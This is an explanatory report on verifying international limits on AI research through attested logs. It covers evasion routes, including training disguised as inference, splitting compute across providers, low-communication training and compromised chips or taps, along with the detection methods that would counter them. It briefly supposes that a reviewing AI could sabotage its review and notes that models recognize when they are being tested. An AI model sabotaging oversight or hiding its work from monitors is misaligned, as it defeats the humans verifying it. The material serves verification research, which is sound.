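# How a state or developer could evade attested logging of AI research, and what would catch it

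## What attested logs record and what they leave out

Attested logging means keeping cryptographically signed records of computing activity, so that an outsider can check which device made a record and whether anyone has changed it since. AI researchers and policy analysts have proposed it to verify international agreements that would slow or restrict AI research, especially research that AI systems do themselves. Data centers would log the work of their chips and of their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction), and a rival government or an international body would check the logs. The literature calls the party being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Restricted research is whatever the agreement forbids, and drafts differ on what that includes.

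No agreement requiring attested logging of AI research is in force, and no one has publicly demonstrated a full logging system in a large data center. Evidence about how well such a system would resist evasion comes from designs, models, pilots, export-control cases and the history of arms inspection.

Logs attract interest partly because there is little else to inspect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, finds AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only input with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

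### From a job to an audited record

An AI agent working on a better training method might write the code for an experiment and submit it as a job to declared chips (chips that the prover has reported to the verifier). *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for use between rival states, describes how devices could record such work.

The chips sit in a unit whose only outside connection runs through a network tap, a simple device that copies the traffic. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string that changes if the data changes and can't be used to recover the data. The verifier receives only the signed hash. The prover keeps the data, which may contain trade secrets and customers' conversations, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.

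Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks the prover for the data behind them. The data go into a sealed computing environment inside the prover's facility. There, machines that each side trusts separately compare the data with the hash, rerun the computation (replay) and screen the result for forbidden work. Only a short verdict leaves the facility. If the prover cannot produce matching data, it fails outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the manifest may be false or the equipment faulty, and an investigation has to determine which. The verifier needs to check only a small share of the hashes because the prover commits to all of them before learning which ones will be picked.

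The number of chips behind one tap depends on the work. For inference, which means running a finished model, it can be a few hundred. Training, which produces or changes a model, connects far more chips, so either the perimeter must enclose the whole cluster or the fast internal network needs taps too. A tap captures only what crosses its link, so the draft offers direct checks of the chips' memory as an optional second source of evidence.

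The design also assumes that the prover can communicate with the monitored unit only across the tapped link. Establishing that takes guards, cameras and inspectors who check the cabling, because cryptography can't do it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, still lists a fully verifiable data center among the things it wants government and industry to build.

### Two models of an agreement

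*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a treaty based on logs of this sort. The AI Futures Project, which also produced the earlier *AI 2027* scenario, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A splits computing between two kinds of data center. Inference data centers run only models on an approved list. They accept any request but release only verified model output, so that nobody can take the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Research data centers allow training runs and experiments. AI agents that do AI research must also run there, under stricter controls. Technology companies still own and operate the data centers, and American and Chinese auditors and monitoring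 devices make sure that each company's machines write their logs.

Those logs feed three databases. A sealed database holds model weights, the intermediate numbers inside running models, some training data and some settings, and no human may inspect it directly. An internal database holds nearly everything else, including code, prompts and the agents' written reasoning, and is open to researchers within the security boundary. A public database records all information that enters or leaves the research center, including researchers' interactions with the cluster and outsiders' queries. An egress limit, which physically caps the rate at which data can leave, is set at about one megabyte per second, and users bid for shares of that capacity.

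The argument for so much publicity is that a company hiding an illegal training run in a research center might fool a few overworked government auditors, but could not predict what analyses the public might run on its logs. That seems right for work inside the center. But publicity also helps a covert project, meaning a party's secret effort to continue restricted research after the agreement takes effect, by leaking algorithmic progress. Plan A's very rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publicity, compared with 47 percent if only researchers and redacted reports could leave the center, and 14 percent if researchers also had to stay inside.

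Plan A deliberately leaves some gaps in the logs. AI work on robots, chip factories or dangerous pathogens must be fully logged, but ordinary commercial use may run with zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no copy of the exchange. Only models behind the frontier qualify for full zero data retention.

The other model is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier when the draft appeared, took about three times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only techniques from an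 approved list.

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must be housed in a declared facility, and each party has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters. A cluster at the limit would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

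Article VII of the draft covers what the declared chips do, and allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, operators' declarations of their workloads, and reruns to confirm those declarations. Articles VIII and IX restrict research itself and rely mostly on people, through interviews, employment records and auditors inside high-risk organizations. Article X applies beyond the declared buildings. It provides for whistleblower protection, national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence) and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. The host must open the site within 24 hours after an inspection is called. Calling one requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so as drafted either could block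 an inspection on its own soil.

Logs matter more under Plan A, because frontier research continues and the verifier has to tell permitted experiments from forbidden ones. Under the Scher draft, most of that research stops, so chip monitoring only has to show that declared chips are running old models or approved training.

### The political position in December 2026

Both models go well beyond anything governments have taken up. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators within each frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments so far as verification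 allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next one, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan for laboratories to agree on the limits and meet safeguards before each step up. Amodei's latest proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their own agreement did not yet exist.

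### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness and completeness, and both checks apply to AI logs. A log is correct if the declared activity is what the prover says it is, and complete if the prover has declared everything it should.

Signatures and random audits help check whether the log is correct. If the manifest describes some traffic as customer chat but the hashed data belong to a training run, an audit that samples that traffic will reveal the mismatch. Designers can also chain the records by including the hash of each record in the next one, so that deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain.

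An attested log doesn't reveal work that never entered it. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared chips and 5,000 secret ones, and runs all its restricted research on the secret chips. Taps hash all traffic from the declared chips, the verifier audits a sample every week, and every sample passes. Each line of the log is true and the chain is unbroken, since a chain can reveal that an entry was removed, but not that one was never made. The verifier learns a great deal about the declared chips but still can't tell whether the state is keeping the agreement.

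Scher writes that all checks on chip use work only on monitored chips, and that their value depends on what share of all relevant chips the monitoring covers. Logs from a declared building can also be incomplete if someone runs a second cable around the tap.

Logs can still help detect a hidden project. Scher expects covert violators to have small secret sites and to want the large monitored clusters for the compute-intensive final training. Inspectors who review training code on those clusters could then find a method that nobody has published or declared, which would be evidence of research done elsewhere. A project that both experiments and trains in secret would avoid this check, but it would need a much larger secret site.

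### Three kinds of evader

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind, and a log constrains them very unequally.

A covert state project is the hardest case. It has good security, it may have secret data centers, and the verifier may not know that it exists. The state also controls much of what surrounds the log, such as the guards, the power supply and the customs records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes, as its worst case, a government working with all of its domestic companies. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge and expects it to grow as AI takes over research work. Most AI research has needed both human experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the experts' work, a project needs only the chips, and fewer people know about it. Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering above any technical check for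 finding such projects.

Known developers, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, have the most skill and the most to lose. They generally obey the law, and the verifier knows where they are. Logging and automated review of their code and model outputs suit them best.

Rogue academics and small groups may act from conviction. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come through a new approach to AI. They may have too few machines to fall under logging. The law is mostly what holds them back. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and lost funding would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

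### When cheating pays

A violator who has to stay hidden fails if exposed even once, so they are easier to stop than an open attacker, who can try again after every failure. The working draft on compute verification takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied "covert adversaries", parties that cheat only if they expect to get away with it. A verification system can deter such parties without making cheating impossible, as long as the risk of getting caught makes cheating not worthwhile.

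Let p be the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught, and G the gain from cheating undetected. The cheater collects G with probability 1 − p and pays C with probability p, so cheating does not pay when

p × C > (1 − p) × G

or, rearranged, when p is greater than G / (G + C).

Suppose cheating gains 100 units if it goes undetected and loses 300 if it is exposed, through sanctions, lost access to chips and rivals who resume their own research. Cheating then has a positive expected value only if the chance of detection is below 100/400, or 25 percent. At 20 percent the expected gain is 80 and the expected loss is 60, while at 30 percent the gain falls to 70 and the loss rises to 90.

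Random audits of a small share of log entries can make detection likely enough to deter a violation, as long as the forbidden work is in the log. If the verifier examines 1 percent of entries and an examination always exposes a false one, the probability of detecting a violation spread over n entries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability passes 25 percent at 29 false entries and reaches about 95 percent at 300. These audits can't detect work on unlogged chips, however many jobs the project runs, so deterring that work depends entirely on other measures.

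The quantities are also less certain than the formula implies. Deterrence depends on the cheater's own estimate of p, which may be wrong. C applies only if the verifier can show that an anomaly was deliberate, and a flipped bit or a software error can also cause a failed hash check. A cheater who can blame the equipment therefore faces a smaller penalty. But if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement.

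G is probably the most contested of the three. A government that expected decisive military advantage from superintelligence might set G at ten times C, which would raise the required chance of detection to 91 percent. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its control might see no gain at all. Deterrence of this kind also allows for an occasional evasion to succeed. Scher and colleagues do not accept that, because they think even one superintelligence, built anywhere, would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

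### The routes around a log

A party that wants to do restricted research without the log showing it has seven broad routes:

1. It can disguise the research as permitted work on logged chips.
2. It can compromise the chips, their firmware (the built-in software that controls them) or the monitoring devices, so that the record is false from the start.
3. It can copy the weights of a declared model to unlogged hardware and run the model there.
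4. It can rely on people and small offline machines that no log covers.
5. It can keep chips off the books and house them in data centers that the verifier has not found.
6. It can move the work to other countries or to contractors.
7. It can use exemptions and definitions under which the research counts as permitted, in which case the log may be both correct and complete and still show no violation.

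## Prohibited research disguised as permitted work

A party that does restricted research on declared chips can use its largest clusters and needs no secret site, but it must disguise the research. It can falsify the log, for example by declaring a training run as inference or one program as another. Or it can keep a true log that reveals little, by splitting the project into jobs that each look harmless, labelling it as product work, or spreading it over several cloud providers so that each part stays under a reporting threshold.

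A false log conflicts with physical facts that a verifier can measure, such as how much data moved between machines. When the log is true but prohibited research is disguised as permitted work, there is no such conflict to find, so someone has to judge what the work was for.

### Power and network signatures

The easiest check for a false log uses data that operators already collect. A large training run draws high, steady power for weeks and moves a lot of data between machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using power, network traffic, and each chip's core and memory activity.

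That accuracy comes from cooperative settings. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training by its power use. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Even with 95 percent accuracy, most flagged jobs would be permitted ones if violations were rare. If one job in 1,000 were a forbidden training run and the classifier misjudged 5 percent of jobs of either kind, then for every 1,000 jobs it would flag about 50 permitted ones along with the forbidden one.

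In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult against a state. They think it might work if the prover gave inspectors temporary access to its code, since the classifier could then learn from correctly labelled examples of the prover's own jobs.

Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that an evader can disguise a training run only by adding activity. Fake internet traffic may make the run look more like a service for customers, but it doesn't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. Their scheme therefore sets a threshold for each of the three. A job above all three counts as training whatever its label, a job above one or two goes to inspectors, and a job below all three passes. The scheme works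 only while training needs that much of each, and new training methods have been reducing the bandwidth required.

### Limits on the links between racks

A verifier can also cap the traffic between groups of machines, which should make large-scale training impractical while barely affecting inference. When many machines train one model, each works on different data and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's numbers. The machines have to combine their gradients before taking the next step. During inference, copies of the finished model serve customers and don't need to exchange anything with each other. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections among themselves and only enough outside bandwidth for text.

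*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in bandwidth between training and running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). At two bytes per parameter, the model's gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes. A group of machines that sends and receives that much every ten seconds during training needs more than 250 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips running the finished model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

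They also built a prototype with two machines and four chips. Training traffic between the machines averaged 1 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text inference stayed near 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of one megabyte per second separated training from inference, but loading a model exceeded it and would need an exemption.

The prototype also caught a simple attempt at evasion using DiLoCo, a low-communication training method in which each machine trains alone for many steps and only occasionally shares its changes. Sharing once every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which triggered the alert. The monitor was software on the prover's own machines, so the result assumes that the prover did not falsify the readings.

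Limits on link speed slow each exchange of data, so low-communication training methods weaken them by making exchanges smaller and less frequent. The training run for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, compressed updates 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. For a trillion-parameter model, the same compression would shrink a four-terabyte update to about 27 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 46 minutes under a cap of 10 megabytes per second for each rack (a cabinet of chips). If a step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps between exchanges take five minutes, so the cap would slow training about tenfold. Ordinary training would have to send at least a terabyte at every step and would slow by a factor of about 10,000.

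The tenfold figure is rough. The Covenant-72B training run used about 20 copies of the model, while a frontier data center would need thousands, and it isn't clear how well the method works at that scale.

Lucid Computing, a company developing a system of this kind, gives a much larger estimate. Its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* puts the slowdown at 350-fold or more, which would stretch a three-month training run to nearly 90 years on the same chips. The design caps each rack of 72 chips at 125 megabytes per second and sends every request to a randomly chosen rack, so racks can't easily pass work to a particular partner. The estimate comes from a model of the system, and an AI did the analysis. Lucid had not yet built the design or tested it against attack.

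The two estimates differ mainly because they assume models of different sizes. Lucid's is for a new model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size it assumes for current frontier models. Training such a model would need the memory of at least 36 racks, so the racks would have to exchange data constantly. A trillion-parameter model would roughly fit in one rack. Lucid's cap would let that model's 27-gigabyte update through in under four minutes, and unless the random routing interfered, training would take less than twice as long as usual. Lucid acknowledges that the design gives weaker guarantees for models below frontier size.

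A tighter cap would do more against smaller models but would start to interfere with legitimate services. Lucid estimates that a busy rack handling many images may take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second, several times the 10-megabyte cap in the tenfold estimate.

Some training may pass under any workable cap. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and most of the computing is inference used to generate those attempts. Other methods change only a small share of a model's weights and so move little data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either kind of training. A cap also can't stop an experiment that fits inside one group of machines, which matters when the agreement restricts research as well as large training runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that developers could arrange dispersed hardware to avoid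 registration and monitoring altogether, but finding that hardware is a separate problem.

### Network taps and replay

A link limit restricts only how much data moves, so the verifier needs the taps and replay described earlier to check which program ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Replay would then expose a training run declared as a chat service, because rerunning the declared chat program would not reproduce the recorded output.

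An honest replay of work on AI chips used to differ slightly from the original in some cases, which gave cheaters an excuse for small mismatches. The chips add long lists of rounded numbers in parallel, and the rounding can depend on how many requests a chip handles at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that modern inference software gives identical results if the verifier knows a few key settings. For each pass through the model, the prover has to record one additional whole number, the number of requests in the batch. The verifier can then treat any mismatch as a failure. An earlier solution used special code to make results independent of batch size, but it reduced throughput by about 20 percent.

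The verifier can afford to replay only a sample. Suppose its replay machines have 1 percent of the data center's capacity and run the prover's programs a tenth as efficiently. They can then replay about one computation in 1,000. If the verifier picks at random, the probability of catching at least one of n false computations is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63 percent for 1,000 false computations and 95 percent for 3,000. In the earlier example of deterrence, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 25 percent, which here happens at 288 false computations.

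The formula counts computations regardless of their size. A thousand false chat replies would achieve very little, but if computations can be any size, a thousand of them could include a whole training run. The sampling therefore protects the agreement only if the size of each computation is limited.

The verifier must also decide whether the program it has replayed is permitted. This is fairly easy in Plan A's inference data centers, because only listed models may run and the verifier can compare code and weights with the list. Without such a list, someone has to classify the program. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can do that correctly for every possible program, so the verifier would have to restrict what kinds of program may run or accept some errors. Reading the program could also expose the prover's trade secrets.

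### Bounding each computation

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a test that avoids revealing confidential information. They call a workload compartmentalized if its traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs, each below a set size. Producing each output from its input must also take no more than a set amount of computing. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training can't have it, even with algorithms designed to beat the test.

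An input of one million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) takes up about two megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens requires a million times as much input, which is too much for the run to pass as a single computation. Splitting the run into a million small steps doesn't help, because each step has to start from the result of the previous one. For a trillion-parameter model, that result takes up roughly 10 terabytes, or five million times as much as the two-megabyte input.

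The bounds also fix the weakness in the sampling calculation, because 3,000 false computations of limited size can't add up to a large amount of compute. If someone managed to disguise a trillion-token run as a million separate requests, the verifier would expect to replay about 1,000 of them.

This is probably the most promising answer to training declared as inference, though so far it rests more on argument than on tests in working data centers. It also covers only frontier training. An AI agent could design a better training method using only inference requests of ordinary size. Declared chips could also generate the attempts for reinforcement learning while a small undeclared cluster trained the model on them, so every request in the log would be genuine inference.

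### When the log is true

Suppose a company has permission to improve its shopping assistant, and its AI agents run 10,000 logged jobs. Two hundred of these test a new general-purpose training method. The log lists them accurately as experiments for the shopping assistant, with the real code and outputs, and every replay succeeds. Replay can't detect the prohibited research because it only checks whether the declared program gives the recorded output. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave it to other methods to determine whether a declared job complies with the rules. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch.

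Power and traffic signatures don't help much either. Scher notes that they might be enough if an agreement banned all new training, but most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way. Developers can also make a model more capable without any training by improving the software around it, and in a log this work looks like ordinary product engineering.

Scher proposes several checks on the content of the work. Nobody has tried them under an agreement of this kind, so most of the support for them comes from precedents in other fields.

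AI-assisted code review seems best suited to detecting a project split into small jobs. An AI system would read all the code at organizations likely to do restricted research, perhaps along with their experiment records and research documents, and report only findings relevant to the agreement. Because it sees the whole codebase, it could notice that 200 apparently unrelated jobs rely on the same new training method. The verifier can use the hashes in the attested log to confirm that the code under review is the code that ran.

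Scher sees two difficulties. Outside inspectors have to confirm that the review happens every time it should, and the reviewing AI has to be good at the task, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the review.

Classifiers would screen prompts, outputs and AI agents' tool use. Many AI companies already do this to catch other prohibited uses, and Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered every exchange would be much harder. Users and AI agents can also disguise the subject of a request.

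Splitting a project into separate questions makes the classifier's task harder still, because a question about why a calculation is unstable could come from a weather forecaster as easily as from an AI researcher. The classifier would do better with the account's full history, but Plan A does not require companies to keep copies of some commercial exchanges. Any classifier would have to screen those exchanges as they happened, and nobody could recheck them later with a better one.

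Pre-registration would require organizations and researchers to file their research plans with the verifier in advance. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations and to leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. It would be more useful combined with an attested log, because inspectors who found an experiment that matched no registered plan could establish a breach without proving what the experiment was for. A cheater would have to register a false plan and then write code that fits it well enough to satisfy a reviewer.

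Even honestly pre-registered projects will sometimes produce forbidden advances, because nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Similar existing systems, such as ethics review for research on human subjects, are also slow, though Scher thinks automation could make pre-registration much faster.

Inspectors could also check whether a company's models improve by more than its declared work can explain. If they do, the company may be doing undeclared research or mislabelling what it declares. But researchers can't yet predict well how much a given change will improve a model, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

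### Splitting work across accounts and providers

Money launderers sometimes split a large payment into smaller ones to stay below the amount that a bank must report, a practice called structuring. Seferis and Fist call the AI equivalent "compute structuring". A developer can run a series of jobs, each starting from the partly trained weights from the last one, or run several at once that periodically share updates. It can also use a different account or provider for each job.

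They propose counting related jobs as one. Cloud providers would verify their customers' identities, record each job's operations, speed and network traffic, and report large jobs to a central body. If the legal threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the central body would start tracking jobs at about 10²⁴. It would add together jobs that run one after another, and parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. A developer would have to split a run at the legal threshold into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below the tracking level.

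A disguised training run would also have to go slowly, because the scheme limits speed too. A typical frontier training run takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would tolerate at most about 18 months. They would set the limit so that a run below it takes at least three years. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be about 1,000 H100-equivalents at full speed, while finishing in 100 days would take nearly 12,000.

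Seferis and Fist consider such a delay effectively safe because the rest of the field will have advanced by then. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so after three years a competitor could match the evader's model with about 1/27 of the computing power. This argument is weaker under an agreement that slows everyone else down. If the best models elsewhere barely improve for three years, a model that arrives three years late could still be ahead.

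Splitting work across providers or accounts also takes a lot of coordination. Moving a large, partly trained model between providers means transferring terabytes of data, and providers already measure such transfers. Separate accounts need separate identities and payments, which leave records and probably involve more people who could reveal the scheme. Ansari describes identity checks that would cover a customer's ultimate owner.

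At present, though, each provider's records cover only its own customers, and someone refused by one provider can try another or go abroad. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle to central reporting is getting the United States, the European Union and China to cooperate. Their method also starts from a customer's identity, so it would be weaker against a government, which can create front companies with genuine documents.

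They identify one case where the method fails: when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. Researchers have trained separate parts of a small model independently and combined them at the end, but nobody has shown that this works at the frontier. Research is closer to this case than training is, because fifty small experiments can share their conclusions by email and don't need to share weights. Their total computing may also be unremarkable. Joining up accounts should therefore work much better against a divided training run than against a divided research program, where the connections are more likely to appear in code, research plans and staff records.

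False alarms limit all these checks. Seferis and Fist prefer to flag too many jobs, and they expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training. That expectation is reasonable for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues requires approval for training runs from 10²² FLOP. With the same hundredfold margin, tracking would begin at 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100-equivalent can perform in about a day. It would then cover university groups, drug companies and many others unconnected to frontier AI.

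*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. If they wrongly flagged one in 1,000, each million workloads would produce 1,000 false alarms. Resolving these could require operators to reveal confidential code or data. Link limits can burden honest operators even when nothing is flagged. Under Lucid's design, AI agents would have to run their web searches and code outside the capped racks, and fine-tuning and experimental code would become much harder to run.

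Inspectors could reduce false alarms by waiting until several signs appear together, such as an unregistered job that also contains a new training method. They would then miss more of the violations that show only one sign.

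## Compromised chips, firmware and monitoring devices

Replay, link limits and code review all depend on records produced by equipment. A party that controls the equipment can run restricted research on declared chips while the log shows something else. The evidence on this kind of evasion comes from security research, paper designs and two precedents from espionage and nuclear arms control.

### How a chip attests to its work

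Many AI chips can already sign reports about themselves. Ansari describes how this works on Nvidia's H100. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. In a process called secure boot, the chip checks at startup that its firmware carries the vendor's signature. It can then sign a report on its own state, and an outsider can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip.

Data centers use such reports to prove, for example, that a device is a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, can prove which code is running inside a sealed area of the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending these piecemeal checks to whole data centers, but notes that the necessary standards don't exist yet.

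The signature proves only that something holding the key signed the report. The report may still be false if someone copied the key, the vendor signed firmware written to falsify reports, the factory built a chip that differs from the published design, or someone swapped or altered the chip during shipping.

A government may have power over all of these links. It can order a domestic vendor to sign altered firmware, place an agent in a factory or open a shipment. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), hidden circuits are mainly a risk during design and early manufacturing, while attacks that take measurements from a working chip are more common once it is in use. The vendor's home government is therefore best placed to add hidden circuits, and the prover is best placed to take measurements because it has the chips in its own building for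 years.

Researchers with physical access have broken commercial trusted-hardware schemes, some working alone on small budgets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the security features of current AI chips unlikely to withstand attack by a state. Vendors usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

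Which side has more to fear depends partly on where the chips come from. If an American company logs its work on Nvidia chips, a Chinese verifier has to consider that the US government could obtain genuine signatures for false reports. If a Chinese company uses the same chips, an American verifier has less reason to doubt the signatures, but China may suspect that the chips are being used to spy on it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. With Huawei's chips, the two sides' positions would be reversed.

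The prover has similar reasons to suspect the verifier's equipment. A network tap handles the prover's confidential traffic, so the prover needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes.

### Crypto AG

Intelligence agencies have exploited trust in a supplier before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They rigged many of its machines so that their codebreakers could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the arrangement in 2020.

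The Crypto AG case mainly supports the prover's fear, since the machines leaked secrets and did not forge evidence. But it also weakens two common answers to the verifier's fear. One is to buy from a neutral country, but Swiss neutrality was part of what reassured Crypto AG's customers. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neutral third parties could verify how chips are made. Those third parties would be worth capturing too. The other answer is to check a device against its design, but Crypto AG's weaknesses were in the design, so a rigged machine would have passed.

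The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company of ties to the West. A rival government is likely to be just as suspicious of foreign monitoring devices in its AI data centers.

### Measuring warheads with instruments that neither side trusts

Arms-control researchers have faced both fears at once. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that each sealed container holds a real one. They could use a radiation detector, but its raw readings would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Researchers have therefore built "information barriers", electronics that analyze the readings and show the inspectors only a yes or no. The host state needs to be sure that the device leaks nothing more, while the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged it to show yes for a fake. Researchers call the inspectors'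 problem authentication.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses two systems for inspecting nuclear warheads. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. According to the draft, researchers have failed in three decades to build a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very minimal chip. The draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in such systems. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed a detector based on a 1970s processor, because nobody making chips in the 1970s could have planned to cheat a future warhead inspection.

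AI monitoring is harder in this respect than warhead inspection. A warhead detector checks one object for one property, while a recorder on a single data center link may have to process 100 gigabits per second continuously, which is far too fast for old processors. Even converting the light in an optical fiber into bits requires a sophisticated chip.

### Sealed enclosures and dedicated processors

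Moving the reporting off the AI chip can make the reports more reliable. Baker and colleagues point out that when the same chip does the work and reports on it, security competes with performance, and commercial pressure favors performance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each device to produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. In the version Ansari describes, the processor sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure that erases the processor's secrets if anyone breaks in. The processor can also use a published design that outsiders can examine.

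A small, dedicated processor should be easier to secure than an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. But publishing its design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and the scheme fails if someone compromises that one processor. The scheme would also take years to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related mechanism, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. The guarantee processor's designers expect that early versions may have to accept weaker security.

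The enclosure can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence for someone to find later. Ansari recommends this standard, which nuclear inspectors use. It is enough to deter a party that must stay hidden, provided inspectors come back and look. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds cameras, sensors or guards, because seals alone probably won't give full assurance against a highly capable state in the foreseeable future. A camera is also an electronic device that someone could rig, but inspectors can at least compare its pictures with what they see in the room, which they can't do with the inside of a chip.

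### Taking chips apart

Inspectors can also remove devices at random and examine them in a laboratory. This works well against a prover that tampers with chips one at a time. Ansari thinks a state with specialist laboratories could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands is economically implausible.

Suppose a prover has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors examine 300 at random and always recognize an altered one, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per chip, destroying the sample would cost $9 million. If the prover has altered only ten chips, the same sample has a 3 percent chance of including one, though ten chips can't do much research.

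Ten compromised taps would matter much more than ten compromised chips, because each tap may cover several hundred chips. A data center with 100,000 chips might have 400 taps, and inspectors would have to examine 100 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. It therefore makes sense to examine a much larger share of the taps than of the AI chips.

Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from a state, because a single change in the design or at the factory can affect an entire production run. If it does, inspectors can test any chip from that run, but the difficulty is recognizing the backdoor.

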